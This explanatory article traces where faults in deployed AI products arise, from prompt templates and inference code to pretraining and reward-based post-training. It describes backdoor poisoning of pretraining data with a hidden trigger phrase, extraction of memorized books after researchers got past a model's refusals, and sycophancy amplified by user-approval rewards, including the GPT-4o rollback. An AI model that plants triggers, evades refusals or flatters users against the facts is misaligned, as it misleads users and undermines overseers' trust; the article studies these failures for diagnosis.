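# Where misbehavior originates in a deployed AI product: the layers from model weights to output filters

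## The path from a user's message to a displayed answer

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Companies rarely offer the public a model on its own. A deployed AI product, such as the assistant on an airline's website, adds code to gather instructions and documents, look up information, and choose words using the model's probabilities. It usually also checks the finished text. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the company that runs the product. One company can be both.

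Misbehavior is any harmful, false or unintended output or action of a deployed AI product, whatever its cause. A layer is one part of the product that engineers can change while the others stay fixed. Misbehavior can start in any layer, though people tend to blame the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives three examples that a user would describe as the model getting it wrong, but that each need a different repair: invented legal citations, an out-of-date regulation that came from a stale search index, and a shift in a model's answers after its provider made an unannounced change.

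Faults like this can last because nothing crashes. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from products with several interacting AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Paul and Nandy traced only 31 of the 150 incidents to the step where the model generates text. That share is a poor guide to how often models are to blame in general, because they included only incidents with two or more components and a documented root cause.

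### One request, in order

In a hypothetical case, a passenger asks an airline's assistant how long she has to claim a refund. The assistant says 90 days, but the airline's rule is 30.

Her message goes first to the wrapper, the product code that chooses the model and its settings, assembles the text for the model, keeps memory and carries out actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this code scaffolding. The wrapper starts with the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's message and the user usually never sees. It adds earlier turns of the conversation and any stored notes about the passenger. It may also search the airline's policy pages and add the results. Finding documents or web pages and adding them in this way is called retrieval. The context is all the text that the model receives for one answer, including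 her question.

The model receives these pieces as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that every chat model works by continuing such a sequence. A template joins the pieces one after another, with control tokens between them to mark whose words are whose. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different control tokens, and the wrong ones make either model drastically worse. If the template omits the tokens that open the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

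OpenAI publishes a template, the harmony format, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a control token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by one of five roles. In order of priority when instructions conflict, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. The model's tendency to follow this order of priority comes from training, since an operator's instruction and a line from a web page are both just text in the token sequence.

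The component responsible for the template varies between products. Ezell and colleagues count the template as scaffolding, whereas OpenAI tells people who use gpt-oss through an API (a programming interface for sending requests to a model) that the serving software handles the formatting. A template fault can therefore be in one product's wrapper and in another's inference code.

The weights come next. These are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn text into probabilities for the next token. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the same weights with example answers and reward signals to shape the model's behavior. After that, the weights are identical for every user until somebody installs a new version.

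Inference code is the software and hardware that compute the probability of each possible next token and pick one, including the load balancing that spreads requests over many servers of the same model. Suppose that after the words "You can claim a refund within" the probabilities are 0.90 for "30", 0.06 for "90" and 0.04 for everything else. Code that always picks the most likely token prints 30, but code that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities prints 90 about one time in seventeen, even when nothing is broken. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The code then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

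Sometimes the tokens form a request to a program instead of an answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes the name of a weather function and the city, then a stop token that signals a call is due, and generation halts. The surrounding code runs the function, appends its result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a new message, and sends the whole sequence through the model again. The model continues the text from there and never contacts the weather service itself. Anything that a called program, such as a database or a calculator, returns to the model is known as tool output.

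The harmony format sorts a model's messages into channels. The "final" channel holds the text for the user, and the "analysis" channel holds the model's reasoning, which OpenAI advises against showing because it does not meet the same safety standards as the final text. The wrapper has to keep the two apart. An output filter, which is a separate check, may then block, replace or delete the answer.

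### The chain as a formula

The whole path fits in two lines:

$$\text{answer} = \text{filter}\big(\text{decode}\big(p(\text{next token} \mid \text{weights}, \text{context})\big)\big)$$

$$\text{context} = \text{template}(\text{system prompt}, \text{memory}, \text{retrieved text}, \text{tool results}, \text{user message})$$

The innermost term, $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{weights}, \text{context})$, is the probability of each possible next token given the model's weights and the text in its context. The function *decode* is the rule the inference code uses to choose tokens from those probabilities. The function *filter* returns the finished text unchanged, something else in its place, or nothing. The function *template* builds one token sequence from its five arguments: the operator's instructions, whatever the wrapper has kept from earlier, retrieved documents, the results of tool calls,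 and the user's message.

The formula hides a loop. Writing $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, each step is really

$$y_t = \text{decode}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{weights}, \text{context}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

so every token becomes input for the ones after it. Once "90" is on the page, a fluent sentence explaining the generous 90-day window is a likely continuation, and the explanation is no sign that a 90-day policy exists anywhere. A tool call adds a larger loop, since its result enters the context and the calculation starts over.

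The wrapper has no symbol of its own because it fills in the others. It selects the weights, sets the options of *decode* and supplies the arguments of *template*. Inference code comes in twice, because it computes $p$ and also draws from it.

One consequence matters more than the notation. Many different inputs to this chain give the same output, so nobody can run it backwards from the answer to the faulty part. In the refund case, any of the following would be enough by itself:

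- Pretraining text full of airlines with 90-day refund windows could leave weights that favor "90" whenever the context gives no figure.
- Post-training that rewarded confident, pleasing answers could make the model state a generous period where it should have said that it had no information.
- The operator could have typed 90 into the system prompt by mistake, and the model repeats it.
- Retrieval could return a policy page that the airline replaced years ago.
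- The tool output could be wrong, for instance if the fare database returns the refund period of a more expensive ticket.
- Inference code on one faulty server could miscalculate the probabilities, so that "90" comes out although the context says 30 and the weights, correctly applied, favor it.
- The wrapper could cut the passage with the 30-day rule to save space, or fetch another customer's conversation from memory.
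- An output filter that swaps unapproved wording for stock sentences could replace a correct "30 days" with an old sentence that has 90 in it.

Pretraining and post-training both act through the weights, so the list has eight entries for seven layers. The user's message is an input to the product, not a layer of it.

In a real case similar to the invented one, Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of any component that compared the chatbot's claims with the actual policy. That may well explain how the false statement reached the passenger, but it doesn't identify which layer produced it.

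### Signatures

What an investigator needs is an observation that one layer would produce readily and another would not. A signature is such an observation, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength. For an observation $O$ and two layers $L$ and $M$:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(O \mid L \text{ at fault})}{P(O \mid M \text{ at fault})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of $L$ against $M$ after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

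Let $O$ be the bare fact that the assistant said 90 days. Any layer in the list could cause that, and if each is about equally likely to, the top and bottom of the fraction are nearly equal. The ratio is then close to 1, so the odds barely change, and the investigator knows that something is wrong but has learned almost nothing about where. An apology from the assistant ("I misread the policy page") doesn't help, because it is another output of the same chain and the model could write it whichever layer had failed. The strength of the evidence depends on how equal the probabilities are, so an observation that is possible under every layer but forty times more likely under one of them is still good evidence.

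Suppose the answer linked to a real page headed "Refund policy 2019" that gives 90 days. Say the chance of seeing this is 0.4 if retrieval is at fault and 0.01 if inference code is (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 40, so an investigator who began with odds of 1 to 2 for retrieval over inference code ends with odds of 20 to 1. But a wrapper that had stored an old copy of the page would be about as likely to produce the same link, so the ratio between retrieval and wrapper is near 1. A signature is therefore evidence for a layer only relative to a particular rival. To compare $L$ with all the other layers together, the investigator has to replace the denominator with the average probability of the evidence under those layers, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.

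A symptom can be weak evidence of a cause even when that cause accounts for most cases of the symptom. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted 705 failures, reported by users of open models, by symptom and cause. Environment and infrastructure faults, such as incompatible libraries or too little hardware, accounted for over half of the crashes. Of the 320 failures with such a cause, 227 were crashes (71%), but so were 204 of the 385 failures with some other or unknown cause (53%). Crashes were therefore only about 1.3 times as common among failures caused by environment and infrastructure faults as among the rest.

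The same study calls incorrect functionality (the model runs, but wrongly) a "distinctive signature for tokenizer defects", which are defects in the component that splits text into tokens. It also finds that environment and configuration problems are still the most likely causes of that symptom. Both can be true because a rare defect that nearly always produces a symptom can still account for fewer cases of it than more common faults that produce it only occasionally. A diagnosis therefore has to consider how common each fault is. Those frequencies probably do not carry over from people who run open models themselves to a commercial product with an engineering staff.

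Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a related approach and treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis acts as a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Their test concerns whether a system as a whole meets some standard, whereas finding the faulty layer means comparing several specific layers that might be at fault.

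### Kinds of access

The signatures an investigator can look for depend on her level of access. The lowest level is black-box access, which lets her send inputs and read outputs but nothing more. Most journalists and users have only this. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because its results are definitely attributable to the system under test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that it keeps auditors from studying components separately, such as input and output filters. The two positions are compatible if "the system" means the whole product, but the objection matters more to anyone trying to find the layer where a misbehavior originates.

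Some APIs also report log-probabilities, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. If the value for "90" is −0.01, the probability was 0.99, so the error probably came from the weights, the context or the computation of the probabilities rather than from an unlucky draw. A value of −3.9 means the probability was 0.02 and the draw was unlucky. The availability of log-probabilities changes over time. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them, though a forum post is weak evidence of company policy.

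The user's machine may hold separate logs. A browser can record the traffic between the page and the server, and an agent that runs locally may keep a file of its commands and their results. Ezell and colleagues note that users may also have details the company lacks, such as the permissions they granted and the software libraries they had installed.

Downloadable weights let an investigator run the model on her own hardware, read every probability and inspect the internal calculations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, place these kinds of access in order: reply text, then word probabilities, then the model's internal values from the output end inward. This ordering covers only the model, and downloaded weights don't include an airline's system prompt or filter.

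The company's records, where it kept them, cover the rest of the chain. Ezell and colleagues ask for each component's inputs and outputs separately, along with change logs for the model and the scaffolding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds internal incident reports, approval emails and request tickets to the records auditors might receive. A company can also give outsiders access to the live system, which in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the ability to switch input and output classifiers on and off. An investigator can then try a controlled replay, running the same input again with exactly one layer changed. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, does this for the model, prompt and tools in turn, and labels a failure "unknown" when the replay cannot identify its source.

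## What pretraining leaves in the weights

Pretraining scores a model only on how much probability it gives to the token that comes next in the training text. Faults from this stage can survive post-training and reach every product that uses the model. Well-known examples are false statements about rare facts, passages copied from the training text, social bias, and erratic output on tokens that almost never appear in that text.

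### Errors on rare facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model will make false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

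Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements, all correct. Four are about Einstein, four are about Marie Curie, and the other two are from obituaries of people mentioned nowhere else. Two of the ten statements are therefore about someone who appears only once, and Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. Alan Turing's estimator uses it to approximate the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. So about a fifth of further birthday questions would be about people missing from the text. A model that imitates the text will give dates for them too, each with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it will be wrong on roughly 20% of birthdays. This would happen even if the model recalled both obituaries perfectly, because the singletons only help estimate how often questions will be about missing people.

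The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability for facts that follow no pattern, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. For ten examples, the third term is so large that the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For 100 million examples with the same singleton rate, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$.

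Any language model can serve as a crude classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. For a birthday missing from the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance. Doubling its error rate of about half means that nearly every date the model writes is false.

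The argument depends on $\delta$ being small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it predicts text poorly, and its $\delta$ is large. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero because any simple rescaling of the probabilities that improved the fit would also lower the error that training minimizes. Post-training has a different objective, so it could teach a model to abstain. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and doesn't make false statements inevitable in a finished product.

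The argument also covers fewer errors than people sometimes assume. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), where the argument originated, finds no statistical reason for errors on facts that the training text states repeatedly, or on systematic facts such as sums. It puts references to books and articles in the first group, so invented citations, perhaps the best-known false output, need another explanation. One possible explanation is that the model fits its task badly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one. Another is that real training text contains errors, which models repeat.

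Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training small models on synthetic biographies and controlling how often each fact appeared. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that false output in Miao and Kearns's simulations varied as the theory predicts. Their Transformer experiments added the biographies by fine-tuning existing models, so they are only indirect evidence about pretraining. False claims about named people in commercial products have been serious enough that one deployer blocked the names with an output filter.

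### Copied text, bias and glitch tokens

A model can also reproduce its training text too closely, which researchers call memorization. They usually measure it by giving a model the start of a known passage and checking whether it continues word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books this way. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few of the books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

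*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models. When simply asked to continue the opening of the same Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book nearly verbatim. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the plain request but produced 95.8% of the novel once the researchers got past its refusals, so a refusal is poor evidence that the weights lack a text. Chance can't explain a copied chapter. The main alternative to memorization is that a search tool could have put the book into the context.

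Social bias appears in the probabilities a model assigns to text. The StereoSet test gives a model matched sentences, one with a stereotype, one with its opposite and one that is irrelevant. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that GPT-2 and other early models consistently gave the stereotyped sentences higher likelihood than their opposites. Such a bias can reach the user without unlucky sampling or a badly worded system prompt.

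Glitch tokens can set off incoherent or policy-violating output when they appear in a prompt. A developer normally fixes the vocabulary before pretraining, and training then has to shape each token's own set of numbers from examples. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to too few examples in the pretraining text, so their numbers never settle. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes finding them by searching for the tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the weights, so a successful repair in one layer doesn't prove that the fault began there.

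### Planted behavior

Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish documents there that teach a future model a hidden behavior, which is called poisoning. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount to write.

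Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behavior, which was to print gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

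They measured the outcome by perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the phrase as success. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the behavior took hold at every model size and the rise exceeded 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

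"Near-constant" describes the range they tested, and applying it to much larger commercial models is an extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a more complex one might take more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behavior survives realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues later found that it can, even when the base model shows little sign of it.

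### From an output back to training text

If a developer publishes a model's training text, an investigator can search it for the model's words. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all of it. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase works much like looking up a word in a dictionary.

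The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the corpus and keeps those whose tokens are jointly least common, about 23 stretches for a 458-token answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open web pages from the training data that contained those words and judge how reliable the pages were.

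A match between an output and the training data shows that the model had an opportunity to learn the wording. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match as a cause of the output. Matches can also fall mostly outside the model's decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that in moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B, 86% of the copied tokens were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. Small edits also disrupt exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke longer pieces of code into short, common fragments and lowered the true source's ranking. Matching can't find a source document for an invented birthday of the kind Kalai and colleagues describe, because none exists.

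Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much the model's error on an output would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. For a training example $z$ and an output $z'$, the estimate is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error on a piece of text, and its gradient $\nabla L$ describes how that error responds to a small change in each weight. $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. The score is high when weight changes that help the model predict the training example also help it produce the output. In 2023, researchers applied an approximation of this score to models with 50 billion parameters, but *TiKMiX* (2025) calls the computation needed to score individual examples prohibitive for large-scale pretraining.

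Influence scores are also unreliable for facts. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that support a given fact or grammatical pattern. For facts and patterns learned only by the model trained with those sentences, they checked whether influence scores picked the sentences out. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the kind that supports it. For facts, the best figure was 35%, and on Wikipedia text it was 26%. Most top-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

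Some facts may have no single source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from the Wikipedia text, accuracy on the facts it covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes recent findings that influence scores can correspond weakly to the effects of changing the data.

Outsiders cannot run either method on a closed model. Exact matching requires the whole training corpus. Influence functions require the weights to compute gradients and training examples to score, so a full search is impossible with downloadable weights alone. The developer of a closed model has both the weights and the training text.

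### Comparing with the base checkpoint

An error points to a pretraining fault if it persists when the host, prompt and settings change and also appears in the base checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved before post-training.

Each change in the first part rules out some other explanations. Running the same weights on another company's servers replaces the inference code, wrapper and output filter. A fresh prompt with nothing else in the context removes hidden instructions, retrieved text, tool output and memory, and a lower temperature makes errors from random sampling less likely. For rare facts, the fault persists if the model's answer is still wrong, even if the wrong answer changes, as it did with Kalai's birthday. If the fault persists through all these changes, it is probably in the weights, but it could have come from either stage of training.

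The Allen Institute released OLMo 3's base checkpoint and the checkpoints after each step of post-training, so researchers can study the stages separately. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave these models 4,442 open questions with many acceptable answers, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They looked for questions on which a model kept giving one answer, then put each one in 30 everyday scenarios. After the first step of post-training, the model answered the butterfly question with "Monarch" every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenarios.

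Biases that survived this rewording affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% in the final one, while biases tied to one wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The stable biases therefore seem to come mostly from pretraining, and the wording-dependent ones mostly from later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases by training different base models on each other's instruction data. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

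Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can also suggest that a misbehavior comes mainly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often models changed an answer because of a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer in the question. Four of five base models did so only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions.

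A single bias can also come from both pretraining and post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender. Post-training raised the odds of a female character to 3.14 times those of the base model, but the base model's stereotypes about particular occupations persisted.

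This comparison is imperfectly controlled because the prompt changes along with the weights. Base models have not learned to follow chat instructions, so Vo and colleagues used a bare question-and-answer layout, and Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to continue. An error may not appear in the base model's output only because the new prompt doesn't bring it out, and planted behavior may stay hidden for the same reason.

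For a closed model with no published base checkpoint, the second part of the signature cannot be checked. Whether an error comes from pretraining or post-training, it will then survive every change an outsider can make, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations stays near 1. Even open releases have gaps. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tracked bias through eight post-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 but could not track it through pretraining for lack of public snapshots.

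Testing whether a bias persists when the prompt is reworded is a partial substitute, since it needs only black-box access. Vo and colleagues used this test on two closed models, Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In OLMo 3, where they could compare results with the base model, the most stable biases matched the base model's top answer 62.3% of the time, and the least stable matched it 20.7% of the time. A bias that persists under rewording is therefore more likely to come from pretraining, but more than a third of even the most stable biases differed from the base model's top answer. Using another developer's base checkpoint is unlikely to help, because bias patterns depend heavily on which base a model started from.

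## What post-training adds or distorts

Post-training usually has two steps, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example responses written by people or existing models, much as it learned to predict web text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

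The ratings come from reward signals, such as a program that checks a math answer or a separate model, called a reward model, that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. OpenAI considers whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Training on reward signals can produce a kind of fault that pretraining doesn't have, in which the model learns exactly what the developer rewarded but the reward didn't match what the developer wanted.

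### How an added signal can outweigh an older one

Developers commonly multiply each signal by a weight and add the results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what a total reward $r$ does to the probability of a response $y$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability before reinforcement learning, $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward reward, and $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates.

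Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model is equally likely to correct it or agree with it. The developer's main signal gives a correction 1.0 and agreement 0.4. The developer then adds a signal based on user approval, which gives a correction 0.2 and agreement 1.0. With $\beta = 5$ (all these numbers are invented), the outcome depends on the new signal's weight:

| Weight of new signal | Total reward, correction | Total reward, agreement | Chance of agreement after training |
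|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 73% |

The main signal's weight is the same in every row. In the middle row, agreement has become more than five times as common, even though a correction still scores higher. A developer who checked only which response scored higher would therefore find nothing wrong.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before reinforcement learning, the rewards in the bottom row would raise that to just 2.7%. In this formula, reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that earlier training left in the weights, and it changes the model's behavior little when the model is already nearly certain.

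Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is wrong. To see how often rewards encourage it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. They also tried generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. Larger batches made the output more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Commercial reward models may behave differently, but nobody outside the companies can score responses with them to check.

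Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the people whose preferences the reward model learned. They conjecture that it is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer responses that confirm it. They didn't test this, but the thumbs-up button in a chat product collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

A signal's nominal weight is also a poor guide to its influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition-math test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for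 correct answers worked better.

Differences in scale between rewards cause similar trouble. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when two rewards with different numerical ranges were added together, one dominated the updates to the model's weights by roughly a factor of ten and the other had almost no effect. Putting the signals on the same scale doesn't fully solve this if they are correlated. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the effective weights, once the correlation is separated out, are $\Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of weights the developer chose and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between signals. If two signals have a correlation of 0.6 and the developer weights them 5 to 1, the effective ratio is only 2 to 1.

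### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had judged the behavior unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

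OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This one combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. It also said that stored memories of a user sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

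OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and some parts of it have better evidence than others. The rollback is evidence that the fault was in the weights, because answers became more balanced after OpenAI restored the earlier weights, although it had also changed the system prompt a day before. The evidence against the thumbs signal is weaker. OpenAI did not describe a training run that removed only that signal, so we can't tell from its account how much the signal contributed.

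Other research makes the mechanism plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants preferred and trusted assistants that validated them, even though the advice left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. The paper also describes an experiment that fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on consequential tasks, especially when the user sounded sad, but scored as well as before on standard benchmarks.

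OpenAI's checks before launch were also poor at detecting sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. That test was a weak safeguard because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

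Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", mostly in tone. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's post, Willison (2025) considers trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat personality problems as grounds for holding back a release.

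The system-prompt change was a temporary patch, as Willison notes. It reduced the misbehavior without touching the weights that produced it.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates how its models came to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

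The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and users who chose "Nerdy" got a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

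$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

This ratio alone can't show whether the system prompt was drawing out an ordinary playful style or something that training had put into the weights. The prompt might explain the figure because it instructs the model to be whimsical, and people who choose a Nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI next compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This explained why training would strengthen the habit under the Nerdy prompt, but not why goblins also appeared without that prompt, since the reward applied only when it was present.

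OpenAI separated a prompt effect from a weights effect by tracking the rate of mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose the rate with the prompt rises from 40 to 120 per 10,000 responses (again invented). If the model had learned only to answer that prompt with goblins, the rate without it would stay flat, say at 1 per 10,000, and retiring the personality would end the problem. If the habit had spread through the weights, the rate without the prompt would rise too, to about 3. OpenAI found that both rates rose, by nearly the same proportion. The ratio of 78 was so high because the prompt multiplied the habit at every stage, but training had also raised the rate without the prompt.

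Later events fit this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

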